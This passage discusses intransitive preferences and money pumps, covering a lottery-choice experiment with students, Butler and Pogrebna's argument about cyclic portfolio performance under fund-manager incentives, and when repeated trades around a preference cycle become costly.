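If all three portfolios run independently, A is the best when it yields 4 and C yields 2, which has probability 4/9. C is the best when it yields 5, with probability 3/9, and B is the best in the remaining 2/9. So someone who wants the best chance of holding the top portfolio should choose A, although C beats A in a direct comparison. If she keeps all three options in mind, she won't pay to exchange A for C, and she escapes the money pump because she no longer acts on the comparison between those two.

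The students in the experiment also chose differently when there was a third option. In the set with X, Y and Z, they chose Z over the certain £10 in 129 of 200 choices. In 97 of those cases, they put the £10 above Z when they ranked all three lotteries. This supports the claim that people's preferences depend on the available options, but not the claim that such preferences are rational.

Butler and Pogrebna go further and argue that transitivity can be costly. Suppose portfolio A usually outperforms B, B usually outperforms C, and C usually outperforms A. A fund manager whose reward depends on choosing the better performer from each pair should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If she infers from the first two comparisons that she should also choose A over C, she will lose more often than she wins. They add that businesses use such incentives.

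This is a good reason to choose C when A is both the only alternative and the portfolio to beat, but it doesn't justify paying to go around the cycle. If a rival holds B throughout, A wins with probability 2/3, B ties, and C wins with probability 1/3. The manager then ranks A above B and B above C, so she would pay to exchange C for B and B for A, but not A for C. She would go around the full cycle only if her rival at each step held the portfolio she had just given up, which doesn't happen in an ordinary series of trades.

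The danger of a money pump also depends on how someone uses the relation. A doctor choosing between two treatments for a patient chooses once, so there is no series of trades to exploit. A policy search that replaces its current policy whenever a new one beats it does make a series of trades, and every trip around a cycle wastes time and computing power even if nobody exploits it.
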